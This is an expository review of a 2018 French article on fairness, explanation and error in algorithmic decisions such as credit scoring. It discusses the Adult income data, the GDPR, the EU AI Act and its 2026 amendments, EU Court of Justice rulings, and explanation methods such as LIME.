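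More likely, it means that over half of the women predicted to have a high income actually had a low one. Suppose the model predicts a high income for 30.4% of men, the share who actually have one. For a ratio of 0.8, it must predict a high income for 24.3% of women, or about 3,935. Only 1,769 women have a high income, so at least 2,166 of these predictions, or 55%, must be wrong.

The same calculation shows that even a perfect predictor would lose accuracy in reaching 0.8. It would start by reproducing the 0.36 in the data, and to raise that to 0.8 by favouring more women, it would have to be wrong about those 2,166 women, 4.4% of everyone in the data. The real models lost less accuracy than this, partly because they had been missing many high-earning women and found some of them with a lower cut-off.

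How harmful these errors are depends on what the prediction is used for. Besse and colleagues say that decision makers usually regard false positives as the most serious errors, and a bank would agree if each one meant a loan default. But here a false positive only means that a woman earns less than $50,000. She may still be able to repay a loan, and her income may be lower because her employer pays her less than a man in the same job. The Adult data do not record loan repayments, so they cannot show how many of the 2,166 would be bad borrowers.

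Using a lower cut-off for women also raises a legal problem, which the authors mention but leave aside. Suppose the cut-off for women is 0.25, and a man and a woman both score 0.4. She gets the loan and he does not. A swap test would detect this at once, and it looks like the kind of distinction by sex that the French penal code forbids in the supply of services. This is the only one of the five remedies that brings the ratio near 0.8, but it is also the most exposed to a complaint from an individual.

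### What European law says about sensitive data

Besse and colleagues present removing the sex column as a test of European law. They incorrectly say that the GDPR recommends leaving the sensitive variable out of machine learning. Castets-Renard, the law professor who co-wrote the 2018 article, did not co-write the paper reporting this test.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. It does not give advice on how to build a model. The special categories include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, but not sex. The paper's test on sex therefore applies a rule that article 9 does not contain. The authors could have tested the real restriction by removing ethnic origin, but they had already dropped it from the experiments.

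Their result still matters for the law, because a company that cannot record ethnic origin cannot calculate a ratio for it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 addressed this conflict in article 10, which requires providers of high-risk systems (which include most credit scoring) to look for bias and correct it. Paragraph 5 let them process special categories of data for that purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission to a new article 4a. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

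Under article 4a, a provider may use special categories of data only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The provider must protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, limit who can see them, and keep them from other parties. It must also record why the data were necessary and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

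The new article extends the permission to companies that merely use a high-risk system, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, but does not require them to look for bias. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies had asked lawmakers to limit such processing to what is strictly necessary. The final text does so.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the obligations on high-risk systems in areas such as credit and employment. A lender may already collect ethnic data under these conditions to check its algorithm for bias, but the AI Act does not require the check until that date.

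Article 4a suits an audit better than the one remedy that worked, which was a separate cut-off for each group. In an audit, a bank can measure its ratio on a sample, correct the model and delete the data. To use a separate cut-off for each ethnic group, it would need every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as it used the rule, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete. Article 4a is not relevant to sex, because sex is not a special category under the definition that the AI Act takes from the GDPR and related EU laws, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The ordinary data protection rules apply to it instead.

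### Adult as a benchmark

The flaws in the Adult data matter well beyond this paper because researchers have used the data so often. In *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe* (2024), Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues list Adult with COMPAS and German Credit as the three most popular datasets in the field. They object that Adult is old and noisy, and report an emerging consensus that researchers should avoid all three as benchmarks unless they can justify the choice. They cite *Retiring Adult* (2021), in which Frances Ding and colleagues offer replacement datasets and caution that results from one place may not hold in another.

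The income threshold is also arbitrary, since there is no reason specific to lending to set it at $50,000. In these data, 30% of men but only 11% of women earn more than that. With a threshold of $20,000, the share of women above it would be much larger, and the ratio would probably be closer to 1.

Legast and colleagues tested how much the choice of data matters by applying one method of reducing bias to three datasets. The method constrains the ratio during training, and they varied the constraint from none to full equality. On Adult, the measures of group fairness generally improved. On COMPAS, they got worse over most of the range before improving. On the records of 649 Portuguese pupils, the unconstrained model was already nearly fair to girls by two of the measures, and the constrained models were never fairer.

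Legast and colleagues describe their unconstrained model on Adult as very close to fairness, whereas Besse and colleagues found a severe bias in the same data. This may be partly because Legast and colleagues subtract one group's rate from the other's instead of dividing them. In the data itself, the two groups' rates of high income differ by 19 percentage points, which looks milder than a ratio of 0.36. But Legast and colleagues used a different algorithm too, so the measure may not explain the whole disagreement.

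Better datasets are hard to find, especially in Europe. Legast and colleagues searched a catalogue of over 200 datasets for open European data from the last 25 years that recorded a good or bad outcome for each person. Only the dataset on Portuguese pupils qualified, and it shows too little bias by sex to be of much use for studying the problem.

The objections apply most strongly to the paper's numbers. The loss of about two points of accuracy depends on the shares of men and women who earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and a French bank could lose much more or much less. The finding that models widen the gap also does not always hold, since even in these data the decision tree did not widen it for ethnic origin.

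The negative results hold up much better, because a single counterexample refutes a general rule. If deleting the sex column fails on Adult, it cannot be guaranteed to work everywhere. The model that passes every swap test does so by construction, regardless of the data's age or country. Logistic regression, which is easy to interpret, also widened the gap, so an interpretable model is not necessarily fair.

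Besse and colleagues go too far, however, in concluding that rules promoting deletion or testing "appeared as irrelevant". When a bank gives women lower scores just because they are women, a swap test still detects it, but a comparison of acceptance rates can miss it if the women are better qualified.

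## Explanations, error rates and outside checks

The article's second and third requirements concern how decisions are explained and how often they are wrong. A bank that accepts men and women at the same rate may still be unable to tell a rejected applicant why it turned her down, or how often it wrongly refuses people like her. By 2018, French and European lawmakers had written detailed rules about explanations but almost none about errors.

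### The rules of 2018

France has restricted automated decisions since 1978, when its data protection law barred anyone from basing a decision with legal effects solely on an automated profile. Besse and colleagues report that few organisations respected this rule and that breaches had brought no penalties.

Article 22 of the GDPR contains a similar rule, which gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if national or EU law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

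The authors think these exceptions substantially weaken the rule. Loans and housing nearly always involve a contract, and websites treat the use of their services as acceptance of their terms. Consent is easy to collect online, but few people who give it understand how their data will be processed. The authors are persuasive about consent, but on contracts they don't examine the word "necessary" closely enough. A bank has to make a decision before it lends, but it doesn't necessarily have to automate that decision fully.

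Law 2018-493, of 20 June 2018, adapted French law to the GDPR. Its strictest rule applies to courts. When a ruling involves judging a person's behaviour, the court may not base it on automated processing that evaluates their personality. Besse and his co-authors quote this rule but do not connect it with COMPAS, although it seems to prevent French judges from basing a ruling on a COMPAS-style score.

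Private firms that rely on a contract or on consent must disclose, on request, the rules behind the processing and its main features, but they may withhold secrets protected by law. Besse and his co-authors object that a firm could easily describe its rules without revealing its secrets.

Public bodies have heavier duties. They may fully automate a decision about a person only if they use no sensitive data and the person can appeal to the administration, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. They must mention the algorithm in the decision, which is otherwise void. On request, they must also disclose:

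- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- which data it processed, and where they came from;
- the parameters and, where relevant, the weights applied to the person's case;
- the operations it carried out.

These four items come from a 2017 decree. The 2018 law added that the body must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them.

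The Constitutional Council reviewed the law before it took effect and drew two further limits from it. A public body may not decide by an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, or if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation. A private firm, by contrast, can use secrecy as a reason not to explain a decision.

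Most of the methods in the article could pass the ban on self-revising algorithms. For example, a random forest does not change its rules if a ministry trains it on last year's files and then does not retrain it. The duty to explain the decision in detail is a bigger obstacle for these methods.

Besse and colleagues conclude that the law leaves "un large espace de manœuvre" (wide latitude) over transparency. They go further in the article's conclusion, saying that the obligation to explain binds only the French administration. This does not fit their earlier description of a duty on private firms, though the exception for secrets may have left little of that duty in practice.

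### Two rulings on credit scores

The EU Court of Justice has since narrowed this latitude. The first case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA would not reveal how it had weighted the applicant's data. It argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duty to explain would fall on the lender, which could not explain the score, rather than on the agency that calculated it.

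The Court also held that article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. In the slides for a talk, *Loyauté des décisions algorithmiques*, Garivier (2020) had instead interpreted it as replacing the old French ban with an individual right.

In the second case, C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula was not enough. It suggested that the company could instead show how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest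 in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

This ruling contradicts the article's description of the GDPR's rights to information as very general and detached from individual cases. It also makes the French exception for secrets hard to defend as a blanket excuse, because the Court held that national law may not fix the outcome of that weighing in advance.

Firms can still avoid article 22 by having an employee weigh the score along with other evidence. The Defender of Rights, the French rights ombudsman, warned in its report *Algorithms* (2020) that such human intervention must not be merely symbolic.

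### Interpretable or only explainable

How much a company can explain depends on its model. Besse and colleagues call a decision interpretable if one can trace it from known characteristics of the case, as with a short decision tree. If one can only identify the characteristics that counted most, they call it explainable. In a forest of several hundred trees, a long career may raise one applicant's score and lower another's, depending on a combination of other variables that nobody can easily describe. They worry that an employer with such a model will point to it instead of giving a reason when a candidate asks why she was rejected.

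French public bodies have to disclose the weights they applied to a person's case, which is easier with an interpretable model. Garivier also thinks the Digital Republic law favours interpretability. A points table can meet this standard, but a list of a million neural network weights would not explain the decision.

European law requires something closer to the weaker standard. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when the decision draws on the output of a high-risk system, such as a credit score, and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions in which a human takes part.

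*EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for companies written before the 2026 amendments, gives 2 August 2026 as the date this right takes effect. The amendments did not postpone article 86 itself, but they postponed the rules that classify a credit score as high-risk to 2 December 2027. If a borrower invoked article 86 today, the bank would probably reply that no system yet counts as high-risk.

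"Can Everyday AI Be Ethical?" allows for an opaque model in medicine if it predicts markedly better, and suggests different rules for different sectors. Garivier illustrates the trade-off with the Adult Income data. His logistic regression was wrong about 16.3% of people and predicted high incomes for women at 0.25 times the rate for men. A random forest, an opaque model, was wrong about 13.9%, with a ratio of 0.38, roughly the ratio in the data. It did better on accuracy and bias but worse on explainability, the article's three requirements. Garivier adds that this is not a general rule.

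### Tools for opaque models

The article describes several ways to find out what drives an opaque model. One is permutation importance, which measures how much a model relies on each variable. Suppose a bank's random forest misclassifies 15% of the loans in a test sample. The statistician shuffles the income column, so that each borrower gets someone else's income, and runs the forest again. If the error rises to 22%, income matters a lot. If shuffling postcodes raises the error only to 15.2%, postcodes seem to matter little.

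The method can mislead if two columns carry similar information. If rent largely reveals income, the forest can still use rent when incomes are shuffled, and both columns will look unimportant. The result is also an average over all borrowers, so it does not explain any single refusal.

Loubes was developing another method with François Bachoc and two other researchers who did not co-write the article. They alter the test sample slightly to raise or lower one variable's average, then observe how the decisions change. Unlike permutation, this shows the direction of the variable's effect, but it still describes only the average effect.

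LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, explains individual decisions. The program creates many slightly altered copies z of an applicant's record and obtains the opaque model's score f(z) for each. It then fits a simple linear rule to those scores by minimising

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − a − b·z)²

where the weight w(z) is larger for copies closer to the real applicant. The coefficients b show which characteristics raised or lowered the score. They are valid only near that applicant, and they depend on how the program makes the copies and how it defines "close".

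The best-known example is a husky that an image classifier mistook for a wolf. LIME showed that the classifier had relied on the snow in the background, because all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. Besse and colleagues present this as a flaw in the training data, but do not mention that Ribeiro and colleagues chose the photographs to produce the flaw and test whether people would notice it. The example shows that LIME can expose a deliberately introduced flaw, but not how often it finds unexpected ones.

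When a borrower is rejected, the authors suggest finding a variable whose change would reverse the decision, such as the income she would need. Researchers often look for the smallest such change, though the authors do not specify this. Suppose a bank gives 10 points for each €1,000 of monthly income and 2 points for each year in the job, and lends to anyone with at least 40 points. An applicant who earns €2,400 a month and has been in her job for four years has 32 points. She would get the loan if she earned €3,200 a month, or if she had been in the job for eight years. Both explanations are true, and the bank can choose which one to give her.

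For an opaque model, the authors would estimate the change using a local approximation such as LIME's. The bank should then run the real model on the altered record, because the approximation may be wrong for an income €800 higher.

The Court suggested this kind of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case. It helps someone who wants to reapply, but is much less useful for detecting discrimination. If the bank secretly gave men three extra points, a man with the same record would need only €2,900, but the woman wouldn't know this because she would learn just her own figure.

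### Publishing the error rate

French law requires polling institutes to publish margins of uncertainty, and Besse and colleagues want a similar duty for algorithms. They compare the designer to a doctor, who must do everything possible with current knowledge but does not have to guarantee a result. They argue that publishing an error rate would make users more responsible and help divide liability when something goes wrong.

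Besse and co-authors claim that the GDPR does not mention error. This is slightly wrong, because recital 71, which they cite for the right to an explanation, also calls for measures to minimise the risk of errors. But recitals are not binding, and this one does not call for publishing error rates.

The comparison with polls is also loose. A poll's margin of error measures how far a sample may differ from the population, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Testing an algorithm on more people does not similarly lower its error rate, which measures how often it is wrong about them.

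A single error rate can badly mislead the person who receives it. Suppose a bank tests its score on 10,000 old loans, of which 500 ended in default. The score flags 300 of the defaulters and 900 of the borrowers who repaid. It misses the other 200 defaulters, so it is wrong about 1,100 people, or 11%. But 900 of the 1,200 people it flags repaid, and a flagged applicant would want to know that the error rate for that group is 75%. Approving everyone would have been wrong only 5% of the time. A useful duty to report error rates would have to cover refusals and acceptances separately, preferably for each protected group.

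Error rates also go out of date, so a rate measured once may not describe next year's decisions. The authors describe Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu outbreaks from people's searches. It made large errors because it tracked media coverage of flu rather than flu itself, and Google abandoned it in 2015. They use the case to make a separate point, that a huge quantity of data does not make up for poor data.

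The AI Act comes close to meeting their demand, but the accuracy figures for a credit score go to the bank that buys it, not to the borrower. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under article 13, those instructions go to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. They must also describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups.

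She may be able to find the instructions herself, because the Act also requires providers to enter them in an EU database that is largely public, with exceptions for areas such as policing and migration. But she would have to know which system the bank used, and nobody has to print the figure on her refusal letter, even though the polling comparison would suggest doing so.

None of this applies to credit scores until December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, a system already in use by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining a credit-scoring model on newer loans would count as such a change.

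The Act also requires "appropriate" accuracy without setting a number. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

### Who should check

Besse and colleagues think no single body can check algorithms for fairness, so they want several. They list public bodies such as the CNIL, the consumer protection and competition authorities and the courts, and ask whether these have the means to do it. They add research platforms, journalists such as those at ProPublica, and data charities, which they say are at an early stage and hard to fund.

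"Can Everyday AI Be Ethical?" also discusses ethics charters, including Cathy O'Neil's proposed Hippocratic oath for data scientists. Its last suggestion is a label that companies could earn through an independent audit. O'Neil's firm ORCAA and the start-up Maathics already offered something similar.

The label is the most concrete proposal, but it raises the same difficulty as discrimination law. An auditor has to choose a measure, and a score can meet a test of equal precision but fail one of equal false positive rates. "Can Everyday AI Be Ethical?" does not say who would choose the measure, or how an auditor would stay independent of the company that pays for the audit.

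"Can Everyday AI Be Ethical?" advises against new legislation for now, apart from a possible duty to display error rates. The 2018 law was only months old, research on the subject was two or three years old, and an explanation that suits medicine might not suit marketing. These are good reasons not to fix a single measure of fairness by law, but weaker reasons to leave private firms without a firm duty to explain, which the authors had identified as a gap.

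The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Under the Act, providers of credit-scoring and recruitment software assess their own systems, so its mark of conformity is not the independent label that Besse and his co-authors had in mind in 2018. In *Risques discriminatoires des algorithmes impliqués dans des systèmes d'IA*, a set of slides on the draft Act, Besse (2022) objected to this self-declared certification and asked what audit would follow once a system was in use.

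### Reception and later statements

The article seems to have attracted little outside discussion. Searches for its title lead mainly to the authors' own pages, such as the site of Castets-Renard's research chair, which lists it under yet another English title that translates *loyauté* as "Loyalty". Other researchers may have cited the article without discussing it. Citations of the confidence-interval paper and the Adult paper are not evidence of interest in this article.

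None of the 34 footnotes in the 2020 report by the Defender of Rights, the French ombudsman, cites "Can Everyday AI Be Ethical?" or its authors, although the report covers the same problems and was written with the CNIL. It draws instead on O'Neil and the Villani report, and makes some similar demands, including impact assessments that cover discrimination. But the ombudsman did not want to wait, and called for stronger duties to explain, for private firms as well as public bodies, and for access to an algorithm's criteria for third parties who want to look for bias. The ombudsman also called for regular checks after deployment, like the monitoring of medicines for side effects.

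Garivier, one of the co-authors, gave a talk under the article's title in December 2020. He repeated its account of the GDPR's exceptions and added the experiments on the Adult data. He also widened the definition of "explainable" to include statements about how a different value would have changed the decision.

In 2018 Besse and his co-authors cited a charter from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other companies as a sign that the industry cared about interpretable systems. Four years later, Besse questioned whether such companies were really altruistic, warned of "ethical washing" and recommended trusting the law rather than ethics. In his slides, he cites the 2018 article for the list of risks and grades the existing law on each. He describes discrimination law as "stricte inapplicable" (strict but inapplicable) and the GDPR as vague on explanation, and for error he lists "néant" (nothing).

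Besse also complained that the draft AI Act protected the company using a system rather than the person it affects, and asked who would be able to see the documentation. Article 86 of the final Act partly addresses the complaint. The European Union's 2026 amendments let public bodies that enforce the right to non-discrimination obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority. In France these bodies would presumably include the Defender of Rights, so a rejected borrower who suspects discrimination would have to persuade the Defender to request the documentation.
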